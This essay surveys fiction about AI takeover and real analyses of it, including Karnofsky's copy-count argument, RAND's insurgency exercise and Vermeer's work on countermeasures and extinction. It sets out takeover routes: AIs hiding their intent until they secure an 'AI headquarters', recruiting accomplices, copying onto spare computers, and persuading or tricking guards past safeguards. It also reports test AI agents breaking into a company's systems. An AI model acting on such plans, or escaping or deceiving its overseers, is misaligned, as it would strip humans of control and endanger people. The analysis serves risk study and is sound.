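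Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but much faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each hour for the captors would give the prisoner about 114 years to think of advice that sounded helpful but led to escape. A "strongly superhuman" mind would also be better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of this would produce any human insight.

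Authors can imitate the weak kind of superintelligence because they have more time than their characters. According to Arbital, the novelist Larry Niven observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character then solves in seconds. The people in "That Alien Message" mainly have more time to think than the slow aliens, so readers can follow their plan. Vinge noted that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, but believed thinking about the strong kind would give better guesses about the future.

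An author can portray a superior mind by showing what it achieves and leaving out its reasoning. In the *Colossus* film, scientists fail to follow the two computers' mathematics, and viewers don't need to understand it themselves. Yudkowsky describes related tricks, such as hiding the materials for a solution in an earlier chapter, choosing only problems that the character can solve, or deciding that a plan which merely sounds clever will succeed. He thinks these tricks work only up to a point. Authors can also use them to help the weaker side. Many good ideas fail in real life, but an author can make a resistance fighter's good idea work when the plot depends on it.

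Vinge advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile. Skynet stays offstage in the first two *Terminator* films, where viewers meet its soldiers and hear about its decisions from other characters. Viewers can more easily accept that Skynet is brilliant because they never see it plan the war.

A third method is to limit the superior mind. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview by Blaschke (2003), Vinge mentions two limits he found useful. One is a disaster that sends civilisation back to a lower level of technology. The other, in his novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, is a set of "Zones", regions of the galaxy that restrict how far technology can advance.

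Other writers killed off the superintelligent character. *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* (2025) discusses J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Its hero, a boy called Victor Stott, dies before he can do much. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's *Seeds of Life* (1951), superhumans who plan to conquer humanity die or degenerate before they can do so. Chiang, a science fiction writer, observes that this solution is available when the superintelligence is an individual. It is harder to use against a machine that has made thousands of copies of itself, unless the author gives all the copies a single point of failure.

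Of these methods, only limiting the machine gives people a better chance. A machine that stays out of sight, or whose thoughts the author never explains, can still be as powerful as the author likes. Branwen's story and *AI 2027* describe their machines' successes without working out every thought behind them, and the machines can win.

### Good-story bias

Even an author who could imagine a perfect takeover might not want to write about it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reasoned that if films, television and novels influence which futures seem realistic to people, they would overestimate the chance of events that make good stories, because these would feel more familiar. He called this *good-story bias*.

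Bostrom's example was a film about humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place. He wrote that such an event might be much more probable than human heroes defeating "an invasion of monsters or robot warriors", but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Audiences therefore rarely see it and may dismiss it as far-fetched. Bostrom recommended giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones, which he thought might raise the estimated risk of a disaster that ends humanity's future. However, he called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

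A rough count of films about AI gives his description some support. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 of them by their endings:

| Ending | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People stop the threat | 81 | 52% |
| AI causes no such catastrophe | 56 | 36% |
| The machines win | 20 | 13% |

Among the films with a catastrophic threat, the machines win in 20 of 101, or about a fifth. Boyd counts permanent enslavement as a win, so this group includes *The Matrix*, and films about sudden extinction must be rarer still. The count is one writer's judgment, and elsewhere in the article he puts the number of films at 61. Some of his classifications are also debatable. For example, he says the threat in the first *Terminator* film is averted, "sort of", although the nuclear war is still to come.

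An invented example shows how little we could learn about real takeovers from such films. Suppose filmmakers choose from 1,000 possible takeovers, and film half of those with a long struggle but only one in fifty of those that end suddenly. If 500 of the takeovers are sudden, they will make 250 films about struggles and 10 about sudden defeats, so about 96% of the films will show a struggle. If 900 are sudden, they will make 50 and 18, and about 74% will still show a struggle. Someone who judged by the films would expect a struggle in both cases, and in the second would be wrong about 90% of the takeovers. Real filmmakers don't start from a list of realistic possibilities, so their films are probably weaker evidence than those in the example.

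The argument therefore gives people a good reason not to expect a long war just because they have seen many films about one. Such a war is still possible, and could be both exciting to watch and likely to happen. Bostrom's correction also makes sense only for people whose expectations came from fiction. Someone who expects a struggle after studying how computers, factories and armies work may have nothing to correct.

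Sudden extinction is only one of the outcomes that would make a dull story. Engineers might notice a fault and switch the machine off within hours. If good-story bias leads people to overlook a quick victory for the machine, it should make them overlook this outcome too. People might also lose their influence so gradually that no scene could show the moment of defeat.

Choosing between these possibilities requires a different kind of evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends breaking a catastrophe into separate questions, including what could start it, how it could spread, what barriers would limit it and what would permanently prevent recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. This test is equally demanding for stories of sudden extinction and stories of decades-long resistance.

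Several well-known works are partial counterexamples to Bostrom's argument because people lose in them. *R.U.R.* succeeded on stage even though nearly all of humanity dies in it, and Underhill ends his story with nothing left to do, so audiences evidently accept defeat at least sometimes. But the characters in these works still struggle. Čapek's characters face a siege, and Underhill and Sledge work on a weapon. *Horizon Zero Dawn* goes further, since its swarm destroys all life on Earth, but most of the action takes place a thousand years later, when there are people for the player to save.

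Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) is closer to the film that Bostrom thought nobody would make. The world's telephone network becomes intelligent and begins to use the systems connected to it. The main characters decide to shut down the satellites that link the network together, but these have already stopped responding. Clarke could tell this as a short story, but a feature film would need more to fill two hours. Yudkowsky and Soares faced a similar problem with Sable, and gave Sable a period of weakness partly to make the story easier to believe.

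## Whether people could resist a real AI takeover

Nobody has fought a machine like Skynet, so analysts have had to rely on arithmetic, comparisons with failed human plans, and exercises in which officials act as if such a fight had begun.

### Losing to machines no cleverer than people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. Many arguments that people would lose rely on a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody has thought of, but Karnofsky thinks the argument works without one. By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to do this, and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together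 to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky imagines an AI, arriving in about 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A company that used the same amount of computing power again could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for one year. The number of copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

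The total depends heavily on both assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in the study he took his figures from. If each copy needed ten times as much, the same total computing power would run only 30 million copies. He says that using all of the study's central estimates would give a larger total, though the AI would then arrive later. He also expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

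Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the computers would make a takeover harder, since most of the servers would be in a few places that people could attack. The AIs would need property where nobody could shut them down, which he calls an "AI headquarters". People might provide it in return for money or promises, or under threat. Until then, the AIs would mostly behave, as would-be rebels do when they have no chance of winning. Keeping AI scarce might not help. If people ran only a few AIs and left most of the world's computers free for other work, an AI that escaped would have plenty of computers to copy itself onto and little competition for them.

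Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, and these might keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs preferred to cooperate against people. His conclusion depends more on this assumption than on the number of copies. If half the AIs stayed loyal, people would have an enormous number of allies as capable as the enemy.

The argument can also start from a single superintelligence that is loose on the internet but lacks the most frightening powers: it can't improve itself or invent new technology. It would still think much faster than people, be able to copy itself, and have every skill people have displayed online. It could earn money, hire people, and use their work to gain more money and influence. Ambitious people already do this, but they can only be in one place at a time, depend on subordinates with their own ambitions,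 and eventually die. A machine that cooperated well with its own copies would escape most of these limits.

The hardest part of a takeover for an AI would probably be preventing anyone from creating a rival AI of similar ability, because a rival could fight back. Without one, the AI could act slowly. It might not even need to hide its existence, because to stop it, people would have to agree to shut it down, even though many of them would be making money from it, and then find every copy.

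### Friction

Both versions assume that the machine can keep turning intelligence into money and money into power without serious setbacks. Adam Elkus disputes this in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis. He borrows the term *friction* from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the faulty information, breakdowns and other problems that spoil plans. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans suffer from friction.

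His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and depended on spies and officers who had good reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear. He commanded a large army but badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. An AI without a body would depend even more on what people told it and did for it.

People also cheat machines. Elkus describes Uber and Lyft drivers who acted together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. He adds that many of the users and clicks on the internet are fake, so an AI that studied people through this data would learn some false things. He points out that American health officials had enormous human and computing power behind them during the Covid-19 pandemic and still failed to get the public to wear masks.

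The comparison with masks is rather weak, because health officials needed almost everyone to cooperate. Karnofsky's AIs need only enough accomplices to rent some buildings and computers, and can ignore everyone who refuses. Putin's failure was also partial, since he stayed in power and kept fighting for years. Elkus concedes that his examples don't "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios, though he thinks they make the scenarios bad science fiction.

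How much friction would protect people depends largely on whether the AI can retry failed steps. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of working. The chance that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the AI can retry any failed step once, the chance of success rises to 99.75% for each step and about 95% for the whole plan. An AI that loses money on one investment can make another, but one that tries to bribe an honest official may not get a second chance, because the official may tell the police. Friction therefore helps people most when they notice the AI's failures and act on them quickly.

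### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

Friction would also hamper the people trying to stop the machine. Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, saw some of this in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In each session, the participants played the president's senior national security advisers in a crisis set a few months in the future.

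The crisis begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

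In the first half, the participants got stuck on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was an AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down computer networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and making plans to disable dangerous robots.

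Learning the answer didn't help them much. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. They also wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Participants in one session pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would use to ask for it.

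Two groups also discussed what ordinary people should do, but neither reached agreement. Some participants thought the government might have to encourage civilians to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The Erewhonians also chose a wrong target when they condemned a harmless mangle after years of argument about which machines to destroy.

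According to Smith and colleagues, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. This is not strong evidence that people would lose, because the researchers had decided in advance how far the AI had spread, and the participants had no time to prepare. The exercise is better evidence of how unready the government was in 2025. The researchers planned to repeat it, giving participants some of the abilities they had asked for, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. That would be a better test of whether preparation helps.

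### Emergency measures

Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers behind the exercise, also looked for ways to fight an AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice.

| Measure | How it might help | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
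| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, which send out an electromagnetic pulse | The pulse could damage the electronics that the AI runs on | Nobody knows how well it would work, it would damage systems that people need, and it could start a nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI would find it harder to spread and coordinate its copies | The internet has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be complete, and essential services would stop |
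| Releasing specialised AI programs to hunt it | They could attack the AI while leaving other systems alone | The idea is speculative, and people might lose control of the hunters too |

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends planning and international coordination before a crisis, but most of all he emphasizes preventing one. The pulse and the internet shutdown would harm people as well as machines, as darkening the sky did in *The Matrix*. But he deliberately leaves out local measures, so his conclusion applies to the last stage of a takeover. A company that finds a dangerous program while it is still on the company's own computers has much better options.

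### Whether anyone would survive

In another project, Vermeer and two colleagues asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They looked at how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that they found extinction very difficult to bring about but not impossible.

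The standard for extinction was high because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. His team judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired every nuclear weapon in the world. Ordinary climate change would leave survivors too. The team could not rule out extinction through disease or a deliberate effort to heat the planet much further, though an AI would have to overcome major obstacles to do either.

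Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and could keep going without human support. The robots in *R.U.R.* suggest that the last condition may be too strict. They can't survive for long without human knowledge, but they last long enough to kill everyone except Alquist. A machine that depended on people might still destroy them if it didn't recognise the dependence, or if it could run on existing supplies until it had finished.

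The Existential Risk Observatory objected to the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that an AI that had taken control would have no need to hurry. It could spend billions of years on its plans, and it could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in many genocides. This is a good reply if the AI's control would be permanent, because the survivors of a nuclear war would then have no more say over the future than the people in the pods of *The Matrix*. But if the machine broke down because nobody was left to maintain it, a few thousand survivors would give humanity a chance to recover. The besieged men in *R.U.R.* hope for this.

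Vermeer doesn't think the study justifies halting AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the gases that heat the planet most and watch more closely for pandemics. These measures would be worthwhile even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

### Making society harder to take over

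In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the assumption that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, since physics, information theory and the limits of computation would still constrain it. They hypothesize that people could protect essential systems with fairly familiar safeguards, including keeping important computers off the internet, enclosing them in metal to block radio signals, limiting how much data can pass in or out, and using encryption.

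The aim is to stop the machine at the power station or laboratory it tries to use, rather than to keep it confined where it was built. Unlike most other safety measures, this does not need the cooperation of whoever builds the AI, which a careless company or a hostile government may not give. Good protection would make a power station harder to seize, both for an AI from any builder and for a human attacker using an obedient AI.

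But human attackers have already beaten some of these safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet reached equipment in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no connection to the internet. Encryption also fails if someone who knows the password gives it away. Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond that persuasion is never certain to work, so a system becomes much safer if the machine has to persuade several people.

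If five guards must all agree before a door opens, and a machine has a 10% chance of persuading each one independently, its chance of opening the door is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if it also has a 1% chance of finding a trick that fools all five together, such as a forged order from their superior, its chance rises to at least 1%, about a thousand times higher. The extra guards help only if the same lie doesn't work on all of them. A machine that can try thousands of doors also has many more chances than one that needs a particular door.

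Participants in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise asked for similar protection, including backup systems for finance, food and health care. Some wanted physical off-switches built into robots, but others worried about security and civil rights, since anyone who could use the switches would have a great deal of power.

Building all this would probably take years, which is too long if a machine becomes dangerous in a few days, as in Branwen's story. It would also go against the way people usually adopt new technology. Karnofsky expects companies to connect AIs to more and more of the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including large numbers of robots and weapons. The machine would then have access to these systems without having to break into them.

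### Which fictional weaknesses might be real

Some of the plot devices that help people win in fiction have real counterparts, and the best supported is the machine's need for people. Karnofsky's AIs have to recruit human allies, Elkus assumes in an argument about friction that AIs will depend on people, and Vermeer's team thought that an AI would have to stop needing people before it could kill everyone. This protection would weaken as machines took over more of the work.

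A single point of failure is realistic only early on, when a dangerous AI might run in a few data centres that their owners could switch off. Once it had spread, people would have to disable its copies all over the world at once. Vermeer's three emergency measures are meant to do this, but he doesn't expect any of them to work reliably. People destroy Archos after a long war, but the best time to strike a real machine's centre would be before a war started.

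The loyal AI ally of science fiction is partly realistic. In every session of the RAND exercise, some participants thought they would need AI to defend themselves against attacks by AI. Nobody knows whether such allies would be dependable in a conflict with other AIs. If Karnofsky is right that AIs might coordinate against people, the AIs people relied on for help could be the most dangerous, because they would already have extensive access.

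Friction is the closest real counterpart to Skynet's poor generalship. A real machine would believe some false reports, and people would cheat it. But a capable planner could learn from these setbacks. Elkus's examples give no reason to expect a machine to keep using the same crude soldiers for decades after they stopped winning.

The humanoids' wish to protect people has no counterpart in this work. Vermeer's finding that an AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it leaves room for a takeover in which many people survive, since the AI might have no reason to hunt down the last of them. They would be much less secure than Underhill, because they would be alive only as long as the AI had no use for their deaths.

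None of the analysts counts on rescue from outside, but people might get proof of the danger while they can still act on it, as Dyson does from the time travellers. A failed takeover could provide this proof if it was frightening enough to convince people and small enough for them to recover from. Karnofsky thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but he doubts that people could rely on them. He compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

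## The dispute over comparing AI risk to the films

Karnofsky and Vermeer write about data centres and emergency shutdowns, but many people who hear about AI risk think first of *The Terminator*. Those who want the public to worry about AI disagree over whether to accept the comparison to the film. Some who think the danger is imaginary also reject the comparison, but for different reasons.

### How a film can mislead people who know it is fiction

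When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people often immediately mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He calls this mistake *generalising from fictional evidence*. Few people who make it believe the films are true, so he has to explain how the films can still mislead them.

Yudkowsky begins with the fact that a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can give probabilities for several and admit to not knowing. He parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero enters an alien spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc with 45%. This is unreadable as a story, but an honest forecast would look rather like it. Choosing the outcome at random wouldn't help. Someone who gives the stock market a 60% chance of rising has to report that figure, because rolling a die and announcing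 that the market will fall would lose the information.

Details make a story vivid but also make it less likely to be true as a whole. *The Matrix* combines many separate assumptions, though people refer to it as if it were one idea. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that someone gives AI takeover a 10% chance. If it happens, they give a 20% chance that the machines keep most people alive. If so, they give a 5% chance that the machines keep those people in pods, and then a 10% chance that the machines also feed them a simulated world. The chance of all four is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

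The film also determines which possibilities people discuss. Yudkowsky treats the idea that AIs will put people in capsules as needing about 100 bits of evidence, enough to pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰. The first 98 bits would narrow these to four, so nearly all the evidence goes into finding the few possibilities that deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the figure of 100, but any large number would support the argument.

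Films also prompt questions of their own, such as who will win the war and who should. People who start from those questions may never ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible, or how much depends on how people build the first one. Some questions assume that the future will be like one film or another. Yudkowsky says journalists have asked him whether it will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot child.

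He thinks audiences treat the films more like history than prophecy. People who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But when he suggests building a very smart AI, someone may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone of someone recalling the fall of an Italian city in the fourteenth century.

Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same, using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about the real world. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character from Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such a link but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware.

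### What the argument allows

People can accept this argument and still learn something from a story. Vinge's decision to weaken his character is some evidence of what he expected, though he may have had other reasons, such as the plot. A story can also raise a question that nobody had thought to ask. A reader of "With Folded Hands" can ask what a machine would do if it had to prevent all harm, and then try to answer without using the humanoids as evidence, since the story can't show how a real machine would behave.

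Reading many stories may protect people from the mistake. Someone who knows a hundred imagined futures is less likely to think that a famous film shows the only alternative to the present. Yudkowsky mainly worries that other people's inventions come to mind so easily that they replace a person's own thinking, and this is more likely when the person knows only one.

Using an example from fiction can still distort an audience's judgment, even when the writer is careful. One of Yudkowsky's readers was writing a paper on whether self-replicating killing machines might exist between the stars. He thought he should credit the novelist Fred Saberhagen, whose "berserkers" are such machines. But when he gave talks on the subject, some listeners didn't take it very seriously, although they might worry about other threats to civilisation. He decided to mention fiction only when it was directly relevant,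 somebody deserved credit, and it wouldn't damage the listeners' judgment too much.

### Objections from people who fear AI

In March 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether the danger was real. Piper, a journalist who takes AI risk seriously, didn't think it looked much like the film. The pseudonymous writer skluug quoted her answer in a 2022 reply. She said stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and shoot everyone had damaged work on AI risk, because people reasonably find them ridiculous. She preferred to compare the danger to the cigarette company Philip Morris.

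Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris. Harris called the idea of AIs that spontaneously turn malicious a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sensible was suggesting that computer chips would disobey the laws of physics and start wanting to be unpleasant to people.

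Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, argues that the risks of AI come from indifference rather than malevolence. The physicist Stephen Hawking similarly described the real risk as competence, not malice. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would be dangerous in this way.

Eden also describes how the films confuse the debate. Critics attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted the researchers, and some have even attributed the plot to people who had taken care to reject it. But he thinks some science fiction has greatly improved people's understanding of how AI might behave, and he finds the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina* (2014) subtler and more rational than Skynet.

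Several people who replied to skluug pointed out that the films locate the danger in armed androids, when the real danger is the intelligence that directs them. A viewer who learned to fear the androids might feel safe with an AI that had no robots, although Colossus rules the world without any. Some of these readers also thought that the films' long battles lead people to expect a war they could win. One argued that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat people almost at once, so a film about humans beating robots in physical fights undermines its own warning.

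### Objections from people who don't

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in the ancestors of humans, violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain status and have more offspring. But intelligence is only a tool, like horns or claws, and doesn't supply a goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so they have no such instinct unless someone gives them one.

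Zador and LeCun use examples of other intelligent animals to argue that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun think worry about Skynet distracts people from likelier dangers, including AI weapons, growing inequality and job losses, which one study they cite estimated at 47% of American jobs in the long run. They write that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would remain under human command.

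This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will want power just because it is intelligent. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on instinct, so elephants are no evidence about it. Thorstad's objection is stronger because it grants that power would be useful to a machine. Zador and LeCun also say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that Asimov's First Law recognizes this. But Thorstad's tomato-watching agent and Williamson's humanoids both produce results nobody wanted while serving goals that people set.

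The two groups object to different features of the film. Piper objects to robots that hate people, while Zador and LeCun object to a machine that will do anything to survive, which is a better description of Skynet. Piper's complaint would largely disappear if the public watched a film with a more plausible machine and no time travel, but Zador and LeCun would like such a film no better, since it would make people more afraid of something the two men don't believe will happen.

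### The case for accepting the comparison

skluug would have answered Yglesias's question with "Yes", leaving out the time travel. The writer's reasoning is that the film contains both claims of the short argument for AI risk, about power and about goals, and that these are also what makes it a believable story. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* isn't asking about an assassin from the future. They want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity.

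skluug argues that critics get the film wrong when they say Skynet acts out of hatred, because it acts to protect itself. skluug suspects they are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which Agent Smith tells Morpheus that humanity is a plague. The finished *Terminator* films support skluug's reading of Skynet, although Cameron's 1982 outline is closer to what Piper described.

skluug also shows how the wish to avoid the comparison can distort the real argument. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews, headed "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier.", described a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AIs seek influence. Matthews presented this as influence over people, through persuasion. Christiano later agreed that the article had made a mistake, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. He also remarked that this scenario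 "really is more like Terminator". In skluug's account, the article misdescribed the film as well, by having people build Skynet in order to slaughter others.

Denying the likeness may also backfire. If an expert says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then explains that machines might kill everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the expert is hiding something. Most people find the plot silly largely because machines exterminate humanity in it, and the warning includes that possibility however it is worded. skluug would rather admit, with some humour, that the warning sounds crazy and then defend it.

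Two asteroid films give skluug a precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter and how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew public attention, around the time that asteroid detection won support from both American parties. But the comet was real and visible through telescopes, so the films may have added little. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

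The weakest part of skluug's case is its conclusion that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. Authors also write these stories because they want a frightening villain and a war. Ghosts are at least as popular in fiction, and that is no reason to think ghosts exist. skluug can defend the two claims about power and goals without citing how many films contain them.

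skluug does accept that the film mostly leaves out superintelligence. But an expert who objects for this reason should say that the danger is worse than *The Terminator*, not that it is unlike it.

### Different answers for different listeners

skluug had called it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the comparison only because it sounds silly. Readers replied that much communication takes place before any real discussion. A busy official may give an idea thirty seconds, and an idea that looks silly won't get more. One reader thought this applied most to AI engineers and people who work on policy, because their jobs attract practical people and many of them were already sceptical. They might also suspect that the speaker had become worried by watching films. skluug conceded that the charge of dishonesty was too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective.

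Given this concession, both sides could be right about different listeners. An expert speaking to engineers could start with the tomato plants and never mention a film. But if avoiding disaster requires a lot of public money, as skluug thinks it might, voters will have to understand the problem, and few will sit through an explanation of instrumental convergence. skluug adds that the Philip Morris example gives listeners nothing to picture. A robot army is an unlikely way for AI to take over, but people can immediately see why it would matter.

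Another reader, who had often explained AI risk to newcomers, reported that the film didn't make the danger seem less plausible to them. The newcomers easily separated the androids and time travel from the central idea, and the comparison made that idea feel more real. This reader had also repeated the usual complaints about Skynet for years before watching *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to find that the complaints were largely wrong. All this is personal experience. One participant proposed testing different messages on groups of ordinary people, which would have been a better way to settle the matter than arguing on a forum.

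### Yglesias and the part that happens offscreen

Yglesias sides with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He thinks most people remember the first two *Terminator* films only for Arnold Schwarzenegger's fights, while the part that resembles AI risk, Skynet starting a nuclear war, happens offscreen. He therefore recommends the comparison as an introduction, as long as the speaker says which part they mean. In a conversation he invents, a stranger asks a safety researcher whether the work is about something like the Terminator. The researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, but that a machine told to defend a country against threats might decide that humanity is the threat.

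Yglesias also thinks the films pose the right political question. He argues that Sarah Connor's raid can't work for long because rival armies will start new projects. He also argues that a country that banned the research on its own would be disarming while its rivals carried on, so somebody has to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. His argument about the raid is persuasive, but he reaches the second conclusion too quickly, because countries can also agree to stop together and check on one another, as the governments do in *Plan A*. The films never show anyone trying this, and viewers who rely on them for their options might not think of it.

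One of Yglesias's arguments is weak. He quotes a BBC article that compares *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which gave people a fear of sharks that the science didn't support. In the article, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook AI Research says that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". Yglesias infers that if the films annoy complacent researchers, worried researchers should embrace them. But the complacent researchers may dislike the films because they know the subject, as a marine biologist might dislike *Jaws*. Their annoyance shows that the films affect people's opinions, but not whether that effect is good.

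Yglesias isn't sure that public awareness of AI risk matters much. If it does, he would like more films on the subject, even ones that get the technical problem wrong. He suggests filming Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots obey the Three Laws. Journalists could then explain to a large audience why the laws wouldn't work.

### "Just science fiction"

Some people argue that AI risk isn't real because it resembles films in which robots rise against humanity. This is generalising from fictional evidence in reverse, because it also uses invented events to judge what is true.

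Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that some real technologies appeared in fiction first. Writers described heavier-than-air flight and journeys to the moon long before anyone managed either. H. G. Wells imagined a nuclear bomb in *The World Set Free* (1914). He was wrong that it would burn for days instead of exploding all at once, but right that a weapon could run on nuclear energy. In 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to build such a bomb before Germany did. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that Roosevelt had read Wells and dismissed the letter as science fiction. In fact, he took it seriously enough to set up a committee on uranium. They conclude that science fiction authors are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" whose words are certain to be wrong.

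These examples refute the claim that nothing in science fiction comes true, but they don't show that AI takeover will. Yudkowsky and Soares picked successful predictions, and science fiction also contains many failed ones. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), Wells sent his travellers into space with a material that blocks gravity, which nobody has found. Roosevelt couldn't have used Wells's record to decide whether to believe Einstein, because he needed to know about uranium.

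The objection is stronger against a particular plot than against the danger in general. The person who gave AI takeover a 10% chance gave the whole story of *The Matrix* a 0.01% chance. Proving that story impossible would lower the chance of takeover only to 9.99%. Critics are right that the film's human batteries are implausible, but this barely weakens the argument for AI risk.

A newer form of the objection appeared in July 2026, after AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a user of the social network Bluesky who dismissed the attack, arguing that the model wasn't sentient and had been "trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". The newsletter replied that the model had still broken into a company, even if it had learned how from stories.

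### *AI Gone Wild*

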